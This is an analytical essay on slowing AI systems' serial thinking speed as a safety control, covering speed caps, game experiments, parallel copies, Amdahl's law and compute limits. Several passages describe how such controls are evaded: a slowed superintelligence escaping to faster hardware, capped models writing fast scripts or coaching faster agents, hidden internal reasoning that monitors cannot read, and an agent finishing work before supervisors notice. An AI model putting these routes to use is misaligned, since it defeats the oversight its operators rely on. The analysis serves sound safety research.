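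Conjecture's agenda contains no speed limit, and several readers pointed this out. One noted that even a faithful copy of a human mind would think orders of magnitude faster on a computer and could copy itself. Another had heard a Conjecture employee describe the plan as AI that is safe to run at human speed, and thought this left little to gain, because one such system does what a company could get by hiring someone. The reader thought a thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed would be a very different system, which nobody knows how to make safe.

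Conjecture's own test for the systems seems to require a cap, though. Under that test, anyone should be able to replace the people in an organisation with these emulations without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. Emulations that worked a thousand times faster than the people they replaced would fail it.

### Intelligence as a product

*Slowed ASI*, a 2024 forum post, made speed the main control (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Its author turned Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence into a formula:

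total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

If this is right, a developer can raise the quality of an AI's thinking and keep the total manageable by cutting its speed by at least the same factor. The author imagines a plant that produces the theory of relativity through slow biological processes over 30 to 40 years, compared with about ten for Einstein. The theory would be just as good, and people would have decades to watch it develop.

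The post suggests using hardware whose physics limits the AI's speed. Even old chips are too fast, since a calculator from the 1960s can multiply faster than any person. The alternatives are computers that work with DNA, enzymes, biological membranes or oscillating chemical reactions, which nobody could speed up past a certain point. Developers would do the first part of the training on fast chips and then move the AI to the slow medium.

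The author also denied that a slowed AI is just a "boxed" AI, meaning one that its developers isolate from the outside world. The author argued that a boxed superintelligence can still outwit its developers, whereas a slowed one thinks more slowly than they do, so they can monitor it and step in. But the extra time helps only if the developers can recognise a bad plan.

A slowed AI also stays slow only as long as it cannot reach faster hardware, and a box is meant to prevent that. The author later accepted much of this. Running a superintelligence on slower computers would amount to a kind of box, because with unlimited time it would escape to better machines.

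The author later made the narrower claim that developers might slow a strong AI enough for weaker overseers to supervise it over a fixed period. The researcher Paul Christiano had proposed using many copies of a trusted AI to supervise a smarter one, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that a large group of copies would stay as trustworthy as its members. Giving a single overseer more time instead of more colleagues might avoid that problem. It would work only if extra time can make up for weaker thinking, which chess programs can help test.

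### Delays, rate limits and slow hardware

An operator can slow a model without changing it. The simplest method is to have the server wait some seconds before it passes on each reply. This takes one line of code, which a single person with access to the server can delete. The delay is the same however long the reply is, so a model that plans 50 actions per reply is slowed much less than one that plans a single action. An operator who wants to limit thinking has to limit the length of replies as well.

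A token rate limit caps the number of tokens a model produces per second. It has to cover the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, since otherwise the model still thinks at full speed and only the answer appears slowly. Limiting output does not slow reading, because the chips process input tokens in parallel. A model capped at 5 tokens per second could still read a 10,000-token report within seconds.

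Developers can get around a rate limit by fitting more thought into each token, and so can a model that adapts to the limit during training. A larger network does more computation per token, and training can shorten the chain of reasoning a model needs for a given answer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) shows a similar tradeoff in the board game Hex, where computation during training can replace computation during play. A company under a speed cap would therefore have a good reason to spend more on training.

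A speed limit set by slow hardware is harder to undo from the outside, but better software can make up for it. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern version of the chess program Stockfish reaches the same strength on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994. Chess programs based on neural networks adapt less well to old machines, so a hardware limit may last longer for today's AI than it would have for Stockfish.

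One reader of the 2024 post suggested slowing ordinary computers instead of building chemical ones. The author agreed that this would be a good way to test the idea but thought it would make escape easier. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at any speed on ordinary chips, while a mind made of DNA reactions would first have to rewrite itself for silicon. Limits built into the chips themselves, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed, would make escape harder than the first approach but easier than the second.

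Chemical computers face the opposite problem in Bostrom's dilemma, since they could be too slow to be useful. Erdil estimates that a large language model performs about 200 multiplications in sequence for each token. If a chemical reaction took an hour to do one multiplication, a token would take more than eight days and a 1,000-token answer about 23 years. An average typist could type that answer in 14 minutes. DNA computers have so far been used only in small demonstrations, and nothing suggests that they would naturally run at close to a useful speed.

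All of these methods slow the model but not the programs it writes, so a capped model that is free to run ordinary software can still act quickly. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a set of fast-moving games, including one in which the player enters a code by clicking keys that drift around the screen. Astra was far too slow to click the keys itself, so when it was free to run code, it wrote a script that found them by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds.

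### What thinking time is worth in chess and Hex

Board games are the best place to measure the value of thinking time because a program's strength can be expressed as a number. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Without search, playing the move its network rates highest, it has a rating of 1,658, about the level of a decent club player. With 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on a home graphics card, its rating is 3,251. Most of the gain comes early, and going from 10,000 searches to 100,000 adds only 137 points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and associates ten times the computing power with 242 more Elo points.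 Software also improved over that period, so hardware may not account for all of the gain.

In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* reports that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games. This result fits a model in which each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation, and the player with the largest number wins.

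These figures give a rough test of the product formula. Suppose a program plays an identical copy of itself that runs at a tenth of the speed, with the same time per move. Under the formula, the slow copy wins about 9 per cent of the games, because its odds of winning equal the ratio of speeds. The Hex rule gives the same result if it holds at that ratio. In chess, the slow copy should score about 20 per cent by the historical figure and about 31 per cent by the deep-search figure. The formula therefore overstates how much slowing weakens a strong chess program that already has plenty of time to think. By the same logic, slowing weakens a program most when it is already short of time.

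Speed is also a poor substitute for quality. The chess project includes a much smaller network that learned to imitate the large one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network has a rating of 2,873. The large one reaches about 3,114 with a tenth of the searches, so it should score about 80 per cent against the small one. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added 176 points to the small network's rating. Even if every further tenfold increase added as much, the small network would need more than 200 times as many searches as the large one to draw level. This counts against having a weak, fast overseer supervise a strong, slow AI, at least where the overseer has to match the AI's own thinking, though checking work may be easier than producing it.

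The multiplication fails for problems that the weaker mind cannot solve in any amount of time. Bostrom defined quality superintelligence by such problems, and a common version of the objection is that a chimpanzee with a million years to think would not discover relativity. One reply is that people and superintelligences might both be "general" intelligences, unlike chimpanzees, in which case enough time would always let people catch up, but nobody knows whether this is true.

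The chess figures also depend on the time allowed per move. With five seconds per move, the program at a tenth of its normal speed completes a tenth of the searches and plays worse. Given 50 seconds per move, it completes all 100,000 and plays as well as before. Slowing both players equally without changing the clock leaves the match even, though both play worse.

### The StarCraft experiment

*Slowed ASI* tested the effect of slowing directly in StarCraft II, a strategy game where players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. It used a text version of the game, built by other researchers, in which a language model reads a summary of the situation and replies with an analysis and a list of about ten actions. The game carries out the actions in order while it waits for the next reply. The paper delayed the replies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2024,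 by multiples of 6.15 seconds, the model's average response time. The model played ten games at each setting against the weakest of the game's built-in programs.

| Added delay (seconds) | Average time per reply (seconds) | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 6.2 | 12.3 | 10 |
| 12.3 | 18.5 | 9 |
| 18.5 | 24.6 | 7 |
| 24.6 | 30.8 | 2 |
| 30.8 | 36.9 | 0 |

The model still played well when replies took three times as long, but it lost every game when they took six times as long. Ten games are too few to show a real difference between nine wins and seven, but the drop from ten wins to none is far too large to be luck.

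The researchers who built the text version made the game wait for the model's replies, and GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games against a much stronger built-in opponent. The author had to let the game run during replies, because added delays would have had no effect in a game that waited. With the game running, the model never beat that opponent, even with no added delay.

The author concluded that the model kept making good decisions and lost only because they came too late. One of the published logs makes this doubtful. Nearly 14 minutes into a game, the model's army consisted of worker units, and it had one building for training soldiers and 12,120 unspent minerals, the game's currency. It recommended several kinds of defence, including automatic cannons, but none of the ten actions it then ordered was to build a cannon.

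That log fits an objection from a commenter, who argued that GPT-3.5 had never learned to play slowly. A fast player wins by controlling each unit closely, while a sensible slow player would build automatic defences and concentrate on the economy and long-range planning. A model that learned at one pace and plays at another will look weaker than it could be, much as a chess program that never practised without its queen plays badly when it starts without one. The commenter thought it dangerous to base a safety argument on such results, because developers would underestimate what slowed systems can do. The remedy would be to train a small system from scratch on a much simpler game, at many speed ratios, and measure how well it can play at each.

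The author replied that this may hold for systems whose intelligence comes mostly from training, but that future reasoning models might not need the practice, because they could notice that they are too slow and work out a better strategy on the spot. This supports the commenter's point, since a model that worked out how to play slowly would do better than GPT-3.5 did. But the author also thought that such models might be the most vulnerable to slowing, since much of their ability comes from reasoning while they work.

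### Games that do not wait

Since then, several research groups have tested models in games that keep running while the model thinks. Most language-model tests have no time limit, and performance on them is a poor predictor of performance in live games.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three simple games that move on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has acted. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the hardware. A model that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step, and 0.05 when it had 4,000. A model that reasoned briefly kept its score as the pace rose, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Running a fast model and a slow one together, with the fast one reading the slow one's unfinished reasoning, worked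 better than either approach alone. The pair scored 0.58 at 4,000 tokens per step.

In November 2026, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues came close to properly testing the commenter's objection in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They trained copies of a small model with four billion parameters on versions of the games Frogger and Snake. In Frogger, the player guides a frog across a road full of moving cars. One copy practised in games that waited for its moves, and a second practised with a fixed thinking limit per move. A third practised in live games that began slowly and sped up, and it saw each change on the board while it was reasoning. The table lists how often each copy won a version of Frogger that none of them had practised on.

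| Tokens per game step | Practised in games that wait | Practised with a fixed limit | Practised in live games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49% | 97% | 95% |
| 200 | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 24% | 69% |

If each game step lasted eight seconds, cutting the model from 400 tokens per step to 50 would be like slowing it from 50 tokens per second to about 6, roughly the effect of a cap near reading speed. Without practice at that pace, the model went from winning half its games to none, but with practice it still won more than two thirds. The model that had practised in games that waited for its moves made no reasoning errors at any speed, but cars hit it while it was thinking. The model that had practised in games that kept running while it thought learned when to think and when to move.

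Much of a slowed model's weakness may therefore come from lack of practice. Schneider and colleagues tested a small model on small games, and they caution that the result may not carry over to other settings. But any company that sold a capped model would train it to run at its capped speed, so a safety test should measure the model after that training. By that standard, the StarCraft experiment probably overstates how much a cap would weaken an AI.

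Much stronger models also struggle with live games. Aggarwal and Welleck built 100 short games and ran each one at normal speed, in slow motion and with pauses for the model to think. Slowing the game is nearly the same as speeding up the model, so the results show how ability changes with speed. GPT-6 Astra, reasoning at high effort, passed 9 per cent of the games at normal speed, 17 per cent when they ran 4 times slower, 48 per cent at 16 times slower and 57 per cent at 64 times slower. It passed 75 per cent when the games paused while it thought.

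Extra reasoning barely improved scores in the live games. Going from low to high effort raised the score from 8 to 9 per cent in live play and from 58 to 75 per cent in paused play. Letting Astra write code raised the live score to 31 per cent, closing a third of the gap between live and paused play.

A strong model can also lose to a weaker one if it is too slow. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six games. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per reply, while Jev, a small model that picks from a list of actions, took about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each reply, but when the games ran live, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

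Pan and colleagues then had the slow model coach the fast one. Between games, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.2 points without any help during play. This is another way around a speed cap, since a slowed model could think in advance and leave the acting to a faster system.

Slowness may hurt most when agents have to work together. *ROAR* (2026) describes tests of AI agents in a multiplayer shooting game. All the models scored lower on average when the game ran in real time, and scores fell most in the cooperative level, where each agent also has to keep up with its teammates. Two small models scored about the same or slightly better in levels that involved competition, presumably because real-time play hurt their rivals more. Agents in a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face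 also depend on cooperation, but they could wait for one another's messages, unlike players in a shooting game.

### Tasks with a clock and tasks without one

A capped model can finish a task in time only if

tokens needed ≤ serial speed × time available

A reply that requires 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second and nearly seven minutes at 5 tokens per second. A seven-minute wait is fine for an email but too long in a live negotiation.

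A cap on thinking speed makes an AI less capable at tasks with a deadline it doesn't control. The deadline can come from moving objects, as in driving or operating a robot, or from an opponent, as in trading or a cyberattack against defenders who are awake. It can also come from the AI's supervisors, because an agent that wants to finish something before they notice has only their response time in which to do it. The cap improves safety most in this last case.

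The cap only delays the result when a task has no deadline, such as proving a theorem, designing a weapon or finding a flaw in a program that nobody is about to fix. A serial speed cap therefore stunts a model by different amounts on different tasks, contrary to what the product formula implies. A twentyfold cap could make a model useless at one dangerous task and leave it just as good at another.

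The line between the two kinds of task can also move. Many tasks with a clock have a part that can be done beforehand. A slowed AI could write scripts or instructions for a faster system in advance, as Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did. Preparation helps less when the situation is hard to foresee, which may be why code recovered only a third of Astra's losses. People can also add a clock to a task that had none. A company that fixes newly discovered software flaws within a day, instead of a month, gives a slowed attacker a deadline it may miss.

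For some live tasks, the best models of late 2026 are already slower than people. *Gym-Anything-RT* reports that one of its researchers tried 20 of the games for the first time and passed nine, taking 2.2 minutes on average, while Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt and passed 9 per cent. On Aggarwal and Welleck's curve, Astra would need to run about 16 times faster to match that player. Cerebras's chips already raise GPT-5.6 Sol's token speed by nearly that much, though whole jobs speed up less. Faster chips could therefore give existing models much of the real-time ability they now lack, with no improvement in their reasoning. A cap near today's standard speeds would prevent that gain, except for what models can recover through practice and code.

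## How parallel copies make up for slower thinking

A serial speed cap applies to each instance separately. Unless another rule limits the number of copies, an operator can respond by running more of them. In the StarCraft experiment and most of the other live games, the slowed model had to play as a single copy, but a company under a cap would have no reason to limit itself that way.

The extra copies would need little extra hardware, because an instance held to 5 tokens per second uses roughly a twentieth of the computing power of one running at 100. The rack that Epoch AI modelled can serve about 11,400 conversations at 35 tokens per second, and it could serve 80,000 at 5 if its memory could hold them all. The cap therefore frees the chips that would run the copies, and how much it slows the operator depends on how well the copies can share the work.

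### Dividing up a single job

Computer engineers met this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to know what a machine would gain from extra processors. Gene Amdahl's argument of 1967 became known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

N is the number of instances, and p is the parallelisable share, the fraction of the job that instances can do at the same time. The remaining steps have to happen in order, so adding instances doesn't make them faster.

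Suppose a cap cuts every instance from 100 tokens per second to 5. Capped copies working in parallel must then finish the job 20 times faster than one capped copy would to match one uncapped instance. If 99 per cent of the job is parallelisable, N copies take 0.01 + 0.99/N of the time one capped copy takes. This equals 1/20 when N is 24.75, so 25 copies are enough. If 90 per cent is parallelisable, the speed-up can't exceed 10, so any number of capped copies would take at least twice as long as the uncapped instance. If 50 per cent is parallelisable, the speed-up can't exceed 2, and they would take at least ten times as long.

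The table shows how fast a team of slow copies would finish, compared with one uncapped instance.

| Parallelisable share | Speed with 20 slow copies | Speed with unlimited slow copies | Slow copies needed to match one fast instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | no number is enough |
| 90% | 34% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 96% | 57% | 125% | 96 |
| 99% | 84% | 500% | 25 |
| 100% | 100% | no limit | 20 |

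Twenty slow copies together write as many tokens per second as the fast instance did, so that column describes an operator that keeps the same computing power. No number of copies can fully undo a k-fold slowdown unless the parallelisable share of the work is above 1 − 1/k. This break-even share is 95 per cent for a twentyfold cap and 90 per cent for a tenfold cap.

The table overstates how well slow copies make up for a cap, because an operator without a cap can also run several instances. On the job that is 99 per cent parallelisable, matching five fast instances would take about 2,500 slow ones, and no number of slow ones could match six. Copies make up for a cap best when the alternative is a single instance. An operator that already runs many copies has used up most of the parallelism in the job, and the cap slows the part that is left.

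Copies also have to coordinate. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term for this to Amdahl's law and concludes that an operator gains far more from dividing a task better, or coordinating it with less overhead, than from adding agents. If coordination took up half of every copy's effort, the example would need 50 copies instead of 25.

In many projects, the AI does none of the serial work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the serial part in Amdahl's formula. Agents do the routine subtasks, and a person has to make each new decision. Capping the AI's speed does not slow the person, so 20 slow copies could recover nearly all the lost time if the routine work divides evenly.

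### Adding workers to a whole field

Research in a field has no fixed end, and models of research progress often use a different formula:

output ∝ speed × N^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the exponent λ (lambda) usually lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, 20 slow copies do as much as one fast instance, as the product formula in *Slowed ASI* assumed. At lower values each extra worker adds less, partly because people duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models what happens once AI can do all AI research. In that model, the strength of this effect helps determine whether progress keeps accelerating or fades.

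Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers. The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary AI companies that differ in staff, time and computing power. One of them has an automated workforce 50 times as large as a normal company's and 50 times as fast. A commenter on the essay calculated that at λ = 0.4, a severe penalty, having 50 times as many workers would be worth only about a fivefold increase in speed. A forecaster in a related debate put the most likely value of λ at around 0.55.

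At λ = 0.5, a 20-fold slowdown takes 400 copies to offset, because the square root of 400 is 20. At 0.55 it takes about 230, and at 0.4 about 1,800. AI companies could run this many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

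The copies would need much more computing power, though, since 400 instances at 5 tokens per second write 20 times as many tokens as one instance at 100. An operator with a fixed amount of computing power can only swap each fast instance for 20 slow ones, which cuts its output by a factor of 20^(1−λ), or 3.9 at λ = 0.55, 4.5 at 0.5 and 6 at 0.4. By this formula, a 20-fold cut in thinking speed slows research about four- to sixfold. The effect on AI research would probably be smaller, since much of that work is waiting for experiments, which the cap does not slow.

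Estimates of λ based on human researchers may not apply to copies of a model. When a research field grows quickly, salaries rise and less able people join, so extra money seems to buy less research. Copies of a model are all equally able, which suggests a higher λ for AI. But identical copies tend to have identical ideas. One commenter on *Slow corporations* feared that 1,000 AI research groups working in parallel might just find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

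### Why the formulas disagree

For a job that is 90 per cent parallelisable and a field where λ is 0.5, Amdahl's law gives a larger speed-up than the research formula until there are 81 copies, when both give 9. With more copies, the speed-up under Amdahl's law approaches a limit of 10, while the research formula gives 100 for 10,000 copies and keeps rising.

This is because the formulas measure different things. Amdahl's law gives the time needed to finish one job, which can't be less than the time taken by the steps that must happen in order. The research formula gives the total progress of many people on many problems, and there is always another problem to start on. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about supercomputers, as Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) explains. People use bigger machines to solve bigger problems, and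 a larger share of the work in a bigger problem can usually be done in parallel.

Under Gustafson's law, a team of N does (1 − p) + pN times as much work as one worker in the same time, where p is the share of the team's time spent on parallel work. Even at p = 0.5, 39 copies running 20 times slower would do as much work as one fast instance. The serial part of each job would still take 20 times as long. A capped company could therefore produce as much as before but take much longer on each job, as a large bureaucracy does.

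The research formula breaks down when the number of researchers gets very large. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to models in which each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. It still predicts that automated research will bring a technological explosion, but argues that nobody can forecast the timing without knowing how quickly people get better at using huge amounts of research effort at once. The formula can also give implausibly low estimates. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers would achieve no more than one researcher working 16 times as fast.

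Amdahl's law is the better guide for a task whose steps are known, such as writing a particular program, while the research formula is better for estimating the output of a whole laboratory, as long as the number of workers does not change too much. Replacing one fast instance with 400 slow ones is already a large enough change to make the formula less reliable.

### What teams of agents gain and lose

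Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law directly in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They gave sets of 20 small programming tasks to teams of one to five copies of the same model. In one version, 18 of the tasks were independent, for a parallelisable share of 0.9. In another, ten tasks formed a chain (0.5), and in a third, 16 depended on one another (0.2).

The teams gained the most when the majority of tasks were independent, as the law predicts. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median team was only 0.88 times as fast. Agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the earlier ones were ready, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. On the most serial tasks, even teams with assigned work were only 1.13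 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

Better coordination helps a good deal. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems that a single agent avoids. Each worker has to rediscover what the coordinating agent already knows, and the workers' results have to be reconciled when they have chosen different names, formats or interfaces. The system starts every worker as a copy of the coordinator's session, which already contains the context, and writes down shared conventions before the work begins. It divides up a stage of the job only if it estimates that this will nearly halve the number of tokens that must be generated one after another.

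Lin and colleagues compared SquidAgent with a single agent, Claude Code, on nine writing and programming tasks, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. SquidAgent finished 2.6 times as fast on average, with slightly better quality. Five of the six other systems tested produced fewer words per second than the single agent. The gain depended on the task. SquidAgent's output per second was three times the single agent's on a collection of separate small games, but 1.8 times on a mathematics reference book whose parts cite one another. It wrote that book's four cross-referencing appendices faster in sequence than in parallel.

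Under a serial cap, AI agents could still copy a coordinator's whole session, which no human team can do. A cap on output would also not slow how fast the agents read one another's reports, so a capped team might lose less time to meetings and handovers than a human team working at the same speed.

Speed is only one reason to use a team, and many experiments measure quality instead. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On a planning test in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. One task was to craft a wall, which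 takes a single agent three steps. The team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting.

Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams scored 0.3 per cent lower than single agents. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. They also used between 58 and 515 per cent more tokens than single agents, depending on how much the agents talked to each other. Kim and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure of 15 times as many tokens, but it compares teams with ordinary chat conversations, not single agents.

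*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) points out that comparisons of agent teams with single agents seldom control for the number of model calls, the total cost or the number of retries, so a team may win simply because it used more computing. This hardly matters for a speed cap, because an operator who wants to get around the cap will gladly pay for more computing. It matters more whether extra spending keeps helping, and in July 2026 the gains seemed to run out sooner for agents than for people. METR (2026) observed that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, though it expected this to change at some point.

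All of these teams were small, and their strongest models are now well behind the best ones. Coordination also depends on which agents communicate. If every agent writes to every other, 5 agents form 10 pairs and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) recommends fixed roles, restricted communication and a coordinator that collects the results, which keeps the number of connections close to the number of agents.

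### Models that think in branches

A single model can also split up its own reasoning. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that learned, by trial and error, when to start several lines of thought at once and when to merge them. The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With about five seconds to answer, the branching model solved 75 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 57 per cent for a model that reasoned in a single line.

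Countdown suits this method well because the player can try many combinations independently. Mathematics problems leave less room for it. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian et al., 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to split its reasoning into parallel branches on competition mathematics. The model was about as accurate as comparable models that reason in sequence, and it shortened the chain of tokens that had to follow one another by a factor of up to about 1.5. That helps a user waiting for an answer, but it is far too little to make up for a 20-fold cap. Stronger models may find more to do in parallel.

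Branching also makes a cap harder to word. If a rule limits each line of thought to 5 tokens per second, a model with 20 branches can write 100 tokens per second in what looks to the user like one conversation. A rule that counts all the branches together would prevent this, but the operator could then divide the same work among separate conversations.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

By far the largest known team of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company launched the first agents on 1 September, and 88 hours later a group of about 10,000 proved that a smooth flow can break down this way. The agents ran on an internal model stronger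 than GPT-6 Astra.

The 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. If all of them ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens per second, close to the standard speed of commercial models. Some probably joined late, since OpenAI moved agents over from other problems, so the actual speed was probably somewhat higher. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or one per 48,000 tokens written. Each agent worked alone for about 20 minutes between messages, which suggests the work divided well.

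Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) prices the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted at $15 million, based on the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million.

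At 5 tokens per second, each agent would have needed about 30 days to write its 13 million tokens, so the proof would have arrived around 1 October instead of 5 September. About 82,000 agents could have written the same total number of tokens in 88 hours. But they could have finished on time only if the longest chain of thoughts, each depending on the one before, had taken less than 11 of the 88 hours at the original speed.

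OpenAI's account suggests a longer chain, in which later stages used the results of earlier ones. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after they had answered it, and gave the answer to the agents working there. Later OpenAI gathered the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others. More agents might have shortened each stage, but nobody knows by how much.

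Going from 41 tokens per second to 5 is an 8.2-fold slowdown. Under the research formula with λ = 0.5, making up for it would take 67 times as many agents, or about 670,000. They would write about 1.1 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $53 million at Willison's rate. A large AI company could afford that for a famous problem but not for everything it does.

OpenAI could also have shortened the month more easily by using a better model. It was still training the internal model, and it switched the agents to an improved version while they worked. A serial cap on agents does not slow training, so by mid-September the capped agents would probably have been running on a better model than the one that found the proof.

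GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verify it. At a tenth of its usual speed, this could have taken up to a week, but a long proof consists of many small lemmas that separate agents can translate at the same time.

A month's delay hardly matters for a question that had been open for about 90 years, but it would matter far more if people needed to stop something that 10,000 agents were doing.

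### More thought per token and longer hours

Developers can also offset a cap by using more computation per token. Erdil estimates in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a leading model of early 2024 used between 10^11 and 10^12 arithmetic operations per token. Even at the higher figure, an instance capped at 5 tokens per second does 5 × 10^12 operations per second. A developer could use 200 times as much computation per token before the instance reached the common estimate for the human brain.

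A cap of 5 tokens per second gives the chips 200 milliseconds for each token. Erdil estimates that they need only about 20, so a network ten times as deep would fit under the cap. It is unknown how much better such a network would think, and training it would cost far more.

A model can also run its input through the same layers several times before it writes anything, and some researchers train models to reason in internal numbers instead of words. A cap on tokens would make that kind of reasoning much more attractive to developers. Using it would be bad for safety, since people and monitoring programs can read a written chain of reasoning but can't yet reliably read a model's internal numbers. A cap on operations instead of tokens would remove this incentive, but it would be harder to check from outside.

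An AI can also make up for slower thinking by working longer hours. A person with a full-time job works about 40 hours a week, and an AI can work all 168. Capped at a human reading speed of 5 tokens per second, an instance would write about 3 million tokens in a week, more than 17 times the 173,000 that an average typist would produce by typing for all 40 hours. To hold the instance to the typist's output, the operator would have to lower the cap to about 0.3 tokens per second or switch the instance off for most of the week.

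An uncapped AI also works at night, but its finished work often has to wait until people return in the morning. Suppose someone gives an agent a job at six in the evening and checks the result at nine the next day. Under a cap that makes the agent 20 times slower, any job that used to take less than 45 minutes would still be ready in time, although the agent could be working all night with nobody watching.

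### Work that a cap still slows

However many copies an operator runs, one limit remains:

shortest possible time = longest chain of dependent tokens ÷ serial speed

A chain of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second and 5.6 hours at 5 tokens per second. Running more copies doesn't reduce this time, although a better model may need fewer steps. Debugging is often sequential in this way because the result of each test determines what to try next. Planning is too when each decision depends on the one before, as in the Minecraft tasks. More copies also can't speed up a project that already has as many agents as it can use.

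Parallel copies can make up for slower thinking when the task is a search. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a program on each independent attempt, one fast instance would need 100 attempts on average. Twenty-three copies running 20 times slower would find a flaw slightly sooner on average, because they make 23 attempts at once. A cap also does little to slow work that consists of many separate small jobs, such as answering customers, translating documents or sending fraudulent emails to a million people.

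A cyberattack involves both parallel and serial work. Attackers can try thousands of targets in parallel, so a cap on thinking speed would barely reduce the number of networks they probe. Once inside a network, they have to look around, steal a password, use it to reach the next machine and look around again. Each step depends on the one before, so a cap would give defenders more time at this stage.

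## Limiting total computation and tokens

A throughput cap limits copies and speed together:

number of instances × serial speed ≤ cap

Under a cap of 1,000 total tokens per second, an operator could run 20 instances at 50 tokens per second or 200 at 5. Once at the cap, the operator could no longer make up for slow instances by adding more. A throughput cap cannot replace a cap on serial speed, however, because it does not separately limit how fast each instance runs.

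The main AI rules don't limit total computation or tokens. They count the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared that threshold with its US and British counterparts and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference, the computation used to run a finished model.

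AI capabilities increasingly depend on inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a shift from enlarging training runs to using more computation to run models. Developers can also trade one for the other, as in the Hex experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training computation by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference computation, and that extra inference stops helping after a certain number of tokens. This tradeoff is a good reason to cap computation for both training and inference.

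### Anthony Aguirre's two limits

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He proposes limits on computation in *How to not build AGI* (2025). He asks governments to ban any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including training, and any system that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Companies would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. When he wrote, no AI system had used 10^27 FLOP in training.

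His caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He thinks a computation limit, unless set quite low, is too blunt to stop weaker systems that could still cause great harm. For those systems he relies on strict legal liability and licensing.

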